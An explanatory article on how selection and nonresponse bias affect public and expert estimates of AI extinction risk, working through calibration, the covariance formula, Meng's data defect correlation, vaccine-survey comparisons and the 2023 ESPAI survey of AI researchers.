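# Selection bias in estimates of AI risk: what public and expert guesses can show

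## What is being estimated, and what would make a guess about AI risk calibrated?

P(doom) is an informal name for the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or some comparably terrible outcome. The term began as shorthand on web forums and among AI researchers, and reached a wider public in 2023, when well-known scientists began to warn of the dangers after the release of GPT-4. Researchers, company executives and journalists now offer estimates that vary widely. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the neural-network research behind today's AI, regards the probability as effectively zero. Roman Yampolskiy, who researches AI safety at the University of Louisville, puts it at 99%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) uses that contrast as the starting point for a survey of AI researchers.

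Newspapers quote LeCun and Yampolskiy as experts, and both are, but their exact figures vary from one report to the next. In 2024 TechRadar's *Top AI researcher says AI will end humanity* put LeCun's estimate below 0.01%, which makes extinction by AI less likely than extinction by asteroid, and Yampolskiy's at 99.999999%. IBTimes UK's *Artificial Intelligence Carries 99.9% Extinction Chance, University Safety Expert Warns* (2026) gives a lower figure for Yampolskiy in its headline. Extinction estimates of 99%, 99.9% and 99.999999% leave survival chances of one in a hundred, one in a thousand and one in a hundred million. The largest of these chances is a million times the smallest, though a reader may take the three estimates for much the same answer. A discrepancy of that size would need explaining if Yampolskiy had calculated the figure, but more likely the nines express how sure he is.

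### Which outcome, and by when

Extinction, the death of every human being, is the narrowest of the outcomes called doom. The mathematician Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, considers only extinction. Surveys of AI researchers often use a broader category, extinction or disempowerment, which adds any similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Here, an AI catastrophe means an AI-caused event that, within five years, kills more than 10% of people alive. With a little over eight billion people in the world, that means more than 800 million deaths. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, imagine a biological and nuclear war in the 2030s, amplified by automated weapons, that kills at least 600 million people, about ten times the toll of the Second World War. At 600 million deaths, that war would fall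 below the threshold, and people could dispute whether AI had caused it.

Less severe harms include accidents and crimes of a familiar size. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public register, holds more than 1,600 reports of alleged harm or near harm. They include a self-driving car that struck a child and a fraud in which scammers used deepfakes to take nearly $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. The register is incomplete because it depends on people noticing and reporting incidents, but the events in it can be counted.

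These outcomes overlap, but they are not all nested. Extinction always counts as extinction or disempowerment, so a coherent estimate for the combined category can't be lower than the estimate for extinction alone. But a permanent loss of control that everyone survives is disempowerment and not an AI catastrophe, while an AI-designed pandemic that killed a billion people and left the survivors in charge of their affairs would be a catastrophe without disempowerment. One person can therefore give quite different probabilities for different outcomes. In 2023, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave about a 20% chance of an AI takeover and about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly ruin its future within ten years of building powerful AI, which is the figure that lists of p(doom) values use for him.

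In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy distinguishes still more outcomes: everyone is dead, everyone wishes they were dead, people have lost their sense of purpose because machines do all the jobs, or humans live on in safety "like animals in a zoo". Press reports seldom preserve such distinctions. Business Insider reported that a study of 2,700 AI researchers indicated a 5% chance of human extinction, although the researchers had answered a question about extinction or disempowerment. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) is vaguer. It summarises the researcher Nikola Jurkovic's warning as one about human survival, critical infrastructure and livelihoods, although a 50% chance of widespread unemployment is a very different forecast from a 50% chance that everybody dies.

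Restating a forecast can also change its deadline. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reported a forecast by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and kept both the outcome and the ten-year limit. Shendruk quotes Hubinger accurately but then restates the forecast as a chance of more than 10% by 2030. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over a decade would mean about 1% a year, while 10% between September 2026 and the end of 2030 would mean more than twice that.

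| Who | Figure | Outcome | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, in TechRadar | below 0.01% | AI wipes out humanity | none |
| Researchers surveyed in 2023 (median) | 5% | extinction or disempowerment | 100 years |
| Hinton, in TechRadar | 10% | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years |
| Hubinger, in McGreevy | over 10% | AI kills all humans | 10 years |
| Jurkovic, in Deccan Chronicle | 50% | "risk to humanity" | 2030 |
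| Yampolskiy, in IBTimes UK | 99.9% | extinction | 100 years |

Some estimates are also conditional. When Fridman asked for the probability that superintelligent AI would destroy civilisation, Yampolskiy asked over what time frame, and Fridman proposed a hundred years. Yampolskiy then argued from the premise that someone builds a general superintelligence, a system better than people at everything, and said that the only way to win is not to build it. Someone who shares his 99% on that premise, but sees an even chance that nobody builds such a system this century, should put the overall risk from it at about 50%. This difference may explain part of the gap between LeCun and Yampolskiy, but it can't explain all of it, because LeCun rejects the danger as well as the timetable.

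### Subjective probability and calibration

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, distinguish three sources of probability estimates. An insurer works inductively from the accident records of similar drivers, a set of comparable past cases that statisticians call a reference class. An astronomer estimating the risk of a giant asteroid impact can add deduction, using thousands of small impacts and the known relation between an impact's energy and its frequency to extrapolate to impacts no one has observed. Extinction by AI has no reference class and no such physical model. That leaves subjective probability, a number for how strongly a person believes something, and Narayanan and Kapoor call these numbers "feelings dressed up as numbers".

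A subjective probability is more useful than the description suggests. A person who holds a belief at 10% should consider a bet at nine to one fair, assign 90% to the opposite belief, and change the figure when relevant evidence arrives. Those rules make a stated probability more informative than a word like "possible", which may cover anything from one in a million to one in two. But they don't make the probability right, since two people can both obey every rule and still give 0.01% and 99%.

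Calibration is the usual test of whether such figures deserve trust. Forecasts are calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events given 10% happen about 10% of the time. If a weather forecaster announces a 10% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rains on about ten of them, the forecaster is calibrated at that level. Anything from four to sixteen wet days would be unsurprising by luck alone, so judging calibration fairly requires many forecasts. Even perfect calibration doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster could achieve it by saying 30% every morning, which wouldn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

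A single day can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because calibration means that the stated probabilities match how often it rains over many days. If the forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain and it rains, that doesn't prove the forecast wrong, since it should rain on one in ten such days. A dry day wouldn't have proved skill either.

Human extinction can happen only once, and nobody would survive it to check the forecasts. Survival would be stronger evidence against some forecasts than others. Someone who puts the risk over the next ten years at 10% gives survival a 90% chance, and someone who puts it at 0.01% gives survival a 99.99% chance. Surviving the decade is only about 1.1 times as likely on the second forecast as on the first, so it would hardly help anyone choose between them. Surviving a century would count heavily against Yampolskiy's forecast of 99.9%, because survival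 is about a thousand times as likely if the risk over that century is 0.01%. The most extreme forecasts of doom are in this sense the easiest to refute, but people who have to decide on AI policy now can't wait for the result.

One way around the problem is to judge forecasters by their record on questions that resolve sooner, such as elections or technical benchmarks. Whether that skill carries over to extinction is a question for the evidence on track records, but Narayanan and Kapoor raise a difficulty that would remain even if it did. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, one of whom reports it exactly while the other never goes below 1%. A judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the exact forecaster would do better on the logarithmic score, a standard measure of accuracy. With an ordinary track record,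 a judge can identify someone who is wrong about events of middling probability, but can barely distinguish someone who says 1% about very rare events from someone who correctly says one in a million.

To substitute for the missing feedback, Karger and colleagues propose dividing accurate forecasters into separate teams and scoring each team on how well it predicts the other's median answer, so that results arrive in days instead of decades. They acknowledge that this method measures agreement with other good forecasters, and is a proxy for truth only to the extent that those forecasters' answers are close to the truth.

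### From the people who answer to the people they stand for

Most published figures summarise many people's answers, so they depend on who answered. The target population is the whole group whose opinion a survey is meant to describe. The sampling frame is the list from which the organisers invite people. In a random sample, chance decides whom they invite, and everyone on the list has a known probability of selection.

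Field's survey shows how much a survey's target population, sampling frame and respondents can differ. The target population was professionals in AI, machine learning and AI safety. The sampling frame consisted mostly of authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but also included around 100 doctoral students, roughly 20 of Field's LinkedIn connections and the safety researchers of a Cambridge fellowship programme. Some of these people were included because of personal connections or affiliations rather than by random selection. Field emailed 1,090 people and 111 answered, about one in ten.

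The mix of respondents affects a survey's average because different groups disagree. Field asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement with the statement that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Safety researchers averaged 1.57 and academics 3.27, but safety researchers made up only about 9% of those who answered. If the sample had been split evenly between the two groups, with everyone's opinions unchanged, the average would have been 2.42, and the result would have moved from mild agreement to disagreement.

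Two kinds of error can make a survey's result differ from the truth about its target population. One is sampling error, which comes from chance in who is selected and shrinks as the sample grows. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the 111 respondents had been a random sample, the margin of error would have been about eight percentage points either way, or about two and a half with ten times as many respondents.

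Selection bias arises when being in the sample is related to the opinion being measured, and a larger sample doesn't remove it. If only half of the 979 people who ignored Field's email would have agreed with the statement, the true share among everyone invited would be 53%, not 77%. Sending ten times as many emails and getting the same pattern of answers would again produce 77%, with a narrower margin of error around the wrong number. Selection bias caused by people not responding is called nonresponse bias. A low response rate makes it possible but doesn't prove that it occurred, because the people who didn't answer may think much as the others do. How large the error can become depends on how closely answering is related to opinion, and a formula describes this relationship.

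The press quotes people without using a sampling frame. When Fridman introduced Yampolskiy, he said that engineers who build leading AI systems mostly put p(doom) at between 1% and 20%, and that it was also important to hear from people who put it at 70%, 80% or 90%. This is a sensible way to choose a guest, but it means that Yampolskiy's figure was part of the reason he was invited. How often such figures appear in the media therefore doesn't show how common they are among researchers.

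### Hype, dismissal and three separate questions

Hype here means a public statement that overstates AI's power or danger relative to what the speaker believes or what the evidence supports. It can be insincere, as when someone privately thinks the risk is 1% and announces 20%, or overconfident, as when someone sincerely announces 20% without good grounds. A speaker is genuinely uncertain, by contrast, when they report a probability they believe and the evidence leaves the matter open. All three speakers can make the same statement, so nobody can recognise hype from the number alone, and tests for exaggeration have to look at private opinions, incentives and behaviour.

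People have several possible motives for exaggerating AI risk. Shendruk, who calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign", thinks it is a safe bet that someone benefits when AI insiders talk about extinction, because the talk distracts from present harms and from those who profit by them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in parts of the AI safety community, a high estimate has become a sign of identity and commitment. LeCun disputes the claim that AI companies exaggerate the risk as marketing, although he isn't worried about extinction himself. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he told Forlini (2026) that warnings from the heads of AI companies are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine".

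People who dismiss AI risk can have motives too. In the same interview LeCun said that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", but LeCun runs an AI company, AMI Labs, and has an interest in the public not fearing its product. Gowers admits in the essay to having avoided the subject for a less commercial reason, the fear that anyone who came to believe in a 30% chance of extinction within five years would feel obliged to make a large effort to prevent it. Gowers compares this to not reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* after hearing that nobody can read it and go on eating meat. Either kind of motive is a reason to look harder at someone's argument, but it doesn't show whether the argument is sound.

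Disputes about these estimates are easier to follow if we separate three questions: what a group believes, whether a particular sample shows what the group believes, and whether the belief is accurate. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in a widely shared post that employees there earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) rejected the prediction but accepted much of Coxon's testimony about what employees believe. Marcus wrote that someone who had spent about three years inside the two companies could presumably report what is commonly, if not universally, thought there, but that other claims were outside Coxon's expertise. Honest answers from a random sample of employees could establish how many share the fear, but not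 whether it is justified.

"Selection" can refer to who answers a survey or to who enters the profession. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people tend to become AI researchers because they already believe AI can change the world, and that this belief makes a catastrophe seem more plausible to them. If so, AI researchers may overestimate the danger, and even a survey of all of them would reproduce the overestimate.

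## How far can an unrepresentative sample mislead?

A short formula gives the size of the error that selection bias causes.

### The covariance formula

Suppose a survey invites N people. Each person has a probability p of responding and an opinion y, which is 1 if they give at least a 10% chance of disaster and 0 if they don't. The average of y over everyone invited, ȳ, is the true share of concerned people, and the average of p, p̄, is the overall response rate.

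The expected number of respondents is the sum of everyone's p, and the expected number of concerned respondents is the sum of everyone's p × y. Dividing the second sum by the first gives the share of concerned people among the respondents, apart from a chance error that shrinks as the sample grows. Dividing both sums by N turns them into averages, and subtracting the true share leaves the bias:

bias = (average of p × y) / p̄ − ȳ = (average of p × y − p̄ × ȳ) / p̄ = Cov(p, y) / p̄

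Cov(p, y) is the covariance between the chance of responding and the opinion. It is positive if concerned people are more likely than average to respond, negative if they are less likely, and zero if concern and responding are unrelated. The formula also works when y is a rating or a probability instead of a yes or no. It doesn't contain N, so sending more invitations to the same kind of people doesn't reduce the bias.

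With only two groups, the true share of concerned people can be calculated from their share among respondents and the response ratio, which is how many times likelier one group is to respond than the other. If concerned people are three times likelier to respond, the odds of concern among respondents are three times the odds among everyone invited. Suppose that 40% of respondents are concerned, which is odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. Dividing by three gives true odds of 0.22, or a true share of about 18%. If concerned people are 1.5 times likelier to respond, the true share is about 31%. If unconcerned people are 1.5 times likelier to respond, it is 50%.

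The covariance formula gives the same answer. If 182 of 1,000 people are concerned, 15% of the 1,000 respond, and the concerned respond at three times the rate of the others, then 33% of the concerned and 11% of the others respond. That is 60 and 90 people, so the concerned make up 40% of the 150 respondents. For two groups, the covariance is the product of their population shares and the difference in their response rates, which here is 0.182 × 0.818 × 0.22, or about 0.033. Dividing by the overall response rate of 0.15 gives a bias of 0.218, the gap between 18.2% and 40%.

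### The dispute over the response ratio

In January 2024, commenters on a forum post argued about the size of this ratio. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) had presented results from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), for which the research group AI Impacts emailed authors at leading AI venues and got answers from 15%. One commenter, lilly, objected that many AI researchers aren't very concerned about the risks, may not have opened the survey for that reason, and would have answered differently. lilly added that response rates below about 70% generally raise worries about nonresponse bias, and that the medical journal JAMA asks for more than 60%.

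Paul Christiano replied with an estimate of how large the bias could be. If concerned researchers were three times as likely as others to respond, Christiano estimated, the true share who gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome would be about 20% (the exact figure is 18%) rather than 40%. But Christiano found a ratio of three implausibly large and would have been surprised even by two, because the invitation described the topic only as progress in AI. The largest ratios between the response rates of demographic groups, such as academics and people in industry, were about 1.5. Christiano expected a similar ratio in either direction, so the true share might be 30% or 50%.

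Even 1.5 may be too high if the bias comes only from demographic differences. For example, if half of all researchers work in universities, where 50% are concerned, and half in companies, where 30% are, the true share is 40%. If the university researchers are 1.5 times as likely to respond, the survey result will be 42%. A difference in response rates between two groups shifts the result only to the extent that their views differ, which here is 20 points. For the bias to reach ten or twenty points, people's views about AI, or something closely tied to those views, would have to affect whether they respond.

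Interest in the topic could have that effect. *The Role of Topic Interest in Survey Participation Decisions* tests the theory that people cooperate more readily with a survey on a topic that interests them, and that payment weakens this tendency. ESPAI paid participants $50, and Christiano similarly argued that if people take part for the money, their views matter less to whether they respond. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases may also be as keen to answer as someone who expects it to kill everyone, so it isn't clear which way interest would bias the results.

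Neither side had a direct measurement. Grace asked where the commenter lilly got the impression that researchers aren't concerned, and why that source was less biased than the survey. lilly cited conversations with two computer science professors, one of whom had said that the results didn't match the views of friends and colleagues. That is some evidence, but a professor's friends and colleagues are also a selected sample, and their response rate is unknown.

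### Why a low response rate permits bias without proving it

A high response rate limits how large the response ratio can be, since no group can respond at a rate above 100%. If 40% of respondents are concerned and 60% of those invited respond, as JAMA would require, the ratio can't exceed about 2.1, even if every concerned person answered. At a response rate of 15%, it could be as high as 10. The journals' thresholds rule out the worst cases, but they don't show how large the ratio is in a survey that falls short of them. Even a survey with a low response rate has no bias if its response ratio is one.

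A survey's response rate is a poor guide to its bias. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) describes a compilation of 59 studies that found very little correlation between response rates and bias. It also describes an experiment in which the Pew Research Center ran its usual five-day poll, with a 25% response rate, alongside a longer and more rigorous one that reached 50%. The results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by four to eight percentage points on the other seven.

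Surveys of volunteering are a counterexample. They overstate how common volunteering is because volunteers are more likely to answer surveys, and the National Research Council notes that the overstatement has probably grown as response rates have fallen. The same difference appears within demographic groups, so the usual statistical adjustments don't remove it. The link makes sense because volunteering and answering a stranger's questionnaire both mean giving up time for other people. For ESPAI to have a similar bias, concern about AI would have to be about as strongly linked to answering an email about AI progress.

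### Meng's identity and the effective sample size

The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, restated the covariance formula in a way that separates the quality of a sample from its size. Instead of each person's probability of responding, he used what they actually did: R is 1 if they responded and 0 if they didn't. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), where f is the fraction of the population that responded. Dividing by f gives

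error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation between responding and the opinion, and σ is the opinion's standard deviation in the population. The equation is an identity, so it holds exactly for any sample, random or not, as long as the recorded answers are true.

In a random sample, ρ is zero on average and differs from zero only by chance, typically by about 1/√N. ESPAI had 18,459 working addresses, as Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report, so chance alone would produce a correlation of about 0.007. If selection pushes ρ above that level, one can ask how small a random sample would have the same typical error. Meng calls this the effective sample size, and it is approximately

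f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

Of the 18,459 people, 2,778 responded and 15,681 didn't. If ρ is 0.05, the effective sample size is 2,778 / 15,681 × 400, or about 71. A correlation of 0.05 would count as negligible in most research, but here it would make the 2,778 answers no more accurate than those of 71 researchers chosen at random. If the survey result were 40%, the true share would be about 34%. The usual margin of error for 2,778 responses is less than two points, which is far too small to include the true figure.

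The response ratio and the correlation both describe the same selection. The table below converts one into the other for a survey with ESPAI's response rate, in which 40% of respondents are concerned.

| Likelier to respond | Response ratio | True share concerned | Correlation ρ | Equivalent random sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 3 | 18% | 0.24 | 3 |
| Concerned | 2 | 25% | 0.15 | 8 |
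| Concerned | 1.5 | 31% | 0.08 | 25 |
| Concerned | 1.27 | 34% | 0.05 | 71 |
| Unconcerned | 1.5 | 50% | −0.08 | 25 |

Even on Christiano's assumption, then, the survey would be only about as informative on this question as 25 random respondents. That is too few to tell reliably whether 35% or 45% of researchers are concerned, but enough to make a share as low as 2% very unlikely.

Nobody can calculate ρ from the responses alone, because everyone in the sample has the same value of R. The calculation also requires an outside record of the truth, such as an election result. Meng used the 2016 US presidential election to estimate a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it in a large survey. With a correlation that small, the answers of 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

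The error, in units of a random sample's standard error, is roughly ρ times the square root of the population. The same reluctance to respond therefore makes a poll's stated margin of error more misleading in a large state than in a small one. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found this pattern again in the 2024 election. The error in the poll's estimate of Trump's vote share was within the expected range in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but exceeded ten standard errors in states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas.

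### Vaccine surveys with huge samples

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) compared three online surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. The first, which Facebook invited its users to take, collected about 250,000 responses a week. The second, the Census Bureau's Household Pulse, collected about 75,000 per round. For the third, conducted for the news site Axios, the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 people from a panel it had recruited by post from a random sample of addresses.

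By mid-May 2021, the Facebook survey's estimate was 17 percentage points too high, the Household Pulse's was 14 points too high, and the small panel's was about four points too high. The official figure fell within the panel's margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds. In April, the Facebook survey's effective sample size was below 10.

Response ratios make these errors easier to compare with the dispute over ESPAI. If about 60% of adults had received a first dose by mid-May, the Facebook survey's 17-point overestimate means that vaccinated people were about 2.2 times as likely as unvaccinated people to end up in its sample. The ratio would be about 1.9 for the Household Pulse and about 1.2 for the panel. These calculations attribute the whole error to selection and use estimates that the surveys had already weighted. Even so, they suggest that a ratio of around two, which Christiano would have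 found surprising in ESPAI, can occur in a survey with ample resources and expert staff.

The comparison with ESPAI has limits. Both large surveys were openly about the pandemic, while ESPAI's invitation revealed less about its content. The large surveys could also miss people by never inviting them. Facebook invited only its active users, and the Census Bureau invited only households for which it had a mobile number or an email address. Ipsos, by contrast, gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had neither. When Bradley and colleagues removed those people, only 21 respondents, from one round, the panel's estimate rose by half a percentage point, further from the truth.

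For ESPAI, the equivalent question is whether researchers who publish at leading venues already differ from the wider field. If they do, the relevant population is the whole field, and the same correlation would produce a larger error because the respondents are a smaller fraction of that population. Otherwise, selection begins when 18,459 people decide whether to answer an email.

*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the *Nature* study, defends the Facebook survey. It accepts that the survey overestimated vaccination, but argues that Meng's framework is of limited use for surveys because it doesn't account for sources of error other than biased sampling. Bradley and colleagues calculated their correlation from the total error, and they acknowledge that it therefore includes any effects of question wording as well as those of selection. The reply also argues that the survey was meant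 to detect trends and local differences, which requires a large sample.

Christiano had argued similarly that nonresponse in ESPAI interferes less with comparisons over time. But Bradley and colleagues found that trends were wrong too, since the Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May. This can happen even if people's willingness to respond never changes. If one group is always 2.2 times as likely to respond as everyone else, a true share of 10% shows up as 20% and a true share of 50% as 69%, so a rise of 40 points looks like a rise of 49.

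Later studies in other countries also found large errors. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared two surveys in India. An international version of the Facebook survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, overestimated vaccination by 37 points on average, while a designed survey of about 2,700 overestimated it by 14. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys and found a median error of 9.8 points. Most overestimated vaccination, but some underestimated it by as much as 10.7 points. Small surveys can be wrong too. Bradley and colleagues examined three further surveys of small or moderate size, and two of them missed the official figure.

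### Shares, means and medians

Selection distorts some summaries of the same answers more than others. Imagine 100 respondents, of whom 40 put the risk at 1%, 40 at 5% and 20 at 30%. The mean is 8.4% and the median, or middle answer, is 5%. Suppose people who would answer 30% were three times as likely to respond as everyone else. Giving each of them a third of the weight of other respondents corrects for this and lowers the mean to 5.1%. The share answering 30% falls from 20% to about 8%, while the median stays at 5%.

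The median doesn't change because it depends only on how many people are on either side of it. People tend to give round numbers, so many of them can share the median answer, and selection must be strong enough to push the midpoint past all of them before the median moves. In the forum discussion, the commenter Joshua Blake guessed that many ESPAI respondents had written 5% to mean a small chance they couldn't quantify. Selection can move the mean more easily, because a few people with very high estimates contribute a large part of it.

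In ESPAI, Grace and colleagues asked about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. The median probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, and the mean was 9%. About 38% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 57.8% gave at least 5%. If those who gave at least 10% were 1.5 times likelier to respond than everyone else, their true share would be 29% rather than 38%, but the median would still be 5%. The median would fall below 5% only if they were more than about 1.7 times likelier to respond.

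If everyone who gave at least 5% was just under 1.4 times as likely to respond as the others, that would be enough to change the median of 5%. The median would therefore stay the same under some, but not all, of the levels of selection that Christiano thought plausible.

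## Do surveys of AI researchers overstate concern?

A widely quoted estimate, that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction, comes from ESPAI, a survey Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023. They published the full analysis in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* two years later.

### The 2023 survey

The sampling frame was everyone who had published in 2022 at the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI or IJCAI, or in the journal JMLR. AI Impacts collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 18,459 worked. It tried to contact the whole frame rather than a random sample, so any selection bias has to come from the choice of venues, missing addresses or who answered.

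Recipients got an advance notice, an invitation that mentioned AI progress but not risk, and at least four reminders. The questionnaire paid $50 and took about 16 minutes, a rate of nearly $190 an hour, but only 15% of recipients answered.

Grace and colleagues asked everyone to assume that high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, will exist at some point. Respondents then divided 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Each respondent also got one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction or disempowerment.

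| Question | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Extinction or disempowerment because humans can't control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

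*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives a mean of 16.2%, more than three times the median, for the first of the three extinction questions. The narrowest question, about loss of control, had the highest median, which is one of several effects of wording in the survey.

Many respondents were both hopeful and worried. About 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more. In a 2023 Generation Lab poll of 216 computer science professors, which Grace and colleagues cite, a similar share (72%) were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up. Professors who reported optimism could therefore also see a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

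The median estimate for an extremely bad outcome was also 5% in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, even though ChatGPT and two well-publicised open letters about AI risk had appeared in the meantime. Part of that fall may be due to a change in who finished the survey. Only 73% of respondents finished in 2022, against 95% in 2023, so the 2022 figures would be too high if those who gave up were less concerned.

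AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads it, wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but AI Impacts had posted none on its blog by early January 2026. Researchers answered the 2023 survey within a year of ChatGPT's release and may well think differently now.

### Those who left partway

Grace promised new results in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a long reply to critics of the survey. One criticism is that researchers who find the idea of extinction by AI silly might quit in annoyance when they reach the questions about it, leaving the worried ones to answer.

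Dropouts and skipped questions could have biased the 2023 survey only slightly. Of the 2,778 people who answered anything, 2,650 reached the end, and on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. AI Impacts also calculated a worst case, in which the 5% who dropped out were the least concerned and the least concerned 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The true median would then be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is still a 5% chance because so many people gave that answer. The 100-year question got few answers because AI Impacts asked it of only about a quarter of respondents, not because most people skipped it, as some readers had assumed.

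Of the people who opened the survey, 492 left without answering anything. They could see three pages before having to answer a question, and the third mentioned extinction. AI Impacts expects that many of them left before reaching that page, and considers the possible bias small. But if all 492 had answered and put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, the share of respondents who put it at 5% or more would fall from 57.8% to about 49%, and the median would fall just below 5%. The share who put it at 10% or more would fall from 38% to 32%. It is very unlikely that all 492 were unconcerned, since people abandon questionnaires for many reasons. But they make up only about 3% of the non-respondents, and the median could also fall below 5% if the other 97% were somewhat less concerned than the people who answered.

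### Those who never opened it

Grace and colleagues drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and looked up their gender, region, career stage, citations and type of employer in public sources. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and people in Asia were 84% as likely. On the measure used for industry and women, those last two figures would be about 65% and 82%.

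These gaps matter only where the groups' views differ. The median answer to the extinction questions was 5% in both industry and academia, so adding more industry researchers would hardly change it. Women expected fewer extreme outcomes, good or bad, but made up only about a tenth of either sample. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction or disempowerment, twice the figure for those who took theirs in Europe or North America. If the survey included too few people who studied in Asia, it would understate concern.

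In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, said she had ignored the survey invitation, as she generally ignores requests for extra work from strangers. She suspected that junior people, who get fewer emails, were more likely to reply. The shortage of highly cited researchers supports her suspicion, but any effect on the results seems modest. Among all respondents, 57.8% put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, compared with 59% of those with at least 1,000 citations and 56.3% of those with at least 10,000. Time in the field made more difference. The share was 48% among people with 20 or more years in their field, so their median estimate was slightly below 5%.

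A demographic comparison can't show whether opinion itself affected who answered. Two professors of the same age, with similar jobs and citation counts, may hold opposite views on extinction, and no public source lists those views. If only the worried one answers, the sample will have the right number of professors, but too many of them will be worried.

To rule this out, AI Impacts relies mainly on the vagueness of the invitation. It argues that people can't select themselves by their opinion of AI risk if they don't know that the survey is about it. The audience at a public event at Harvard suggests how strong self-selection can be without such a precaution. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's mean estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 50.5% before the event. That is about three times the mean among ESPAI respondents,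 but the comparison is rough because the audience wasn't a sample of AI researchers, the wording differed slightly, and the event took place more than two years after the survey.

The ESPAI invitation did give some information about the survey, however. It carried some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, which had received a lot of press. In the forum discussion, lilly argued that people who knew the earlier surveys were more likely to respond. But Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence who knew what to expect, told Scientific American that he had read the questions and declined to take part because many of them, "as in previous years", took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Dietterich's opinion clearly kept him out of the sample, whereas Mitchell's full inbox would have kept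 her out whatever she thought about extinction.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to think that cases like Dietterich's are too rare to matter much:

- In 2016, when few people had heard of AI Impacts, respondents gave the same median for an extremely bad outcome as in 2023.
- In 2023 the survey added four venues whose authors were less likely to have seen it before, and their answers were similar to those from the two original venues.
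- In 2022 Grace tried invitations with different logos, including those of Oxford University and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI, and response rates stayed at 8% to 9% before reminders.

The logo trial is weaker evidence than it looks because it measured how many people responded, not which ones. Grace grants that it wasn't a careful experiment. A logo that attracted a hundred worried researchers and put off a hundred sceptics would shift the results without changing the response rate. The agreement between years and venues is better evidence against recognition as a cause, but it can't rule out a bias present in all of them.

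In 2024 AI Impacts added a link for people to explain why they didn't want to take part. Only 12 of the tens of thousands of recipients used it, and two of them said they declined partly to prevent what such research might lead to, such as campaigns to slow AI down. People with a complaint are probably more likely to explain a refusal, so these responses show that some people refuse on principle but give almost no evidence of how many do.

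### Were the respondents AI safety enthusiasts?

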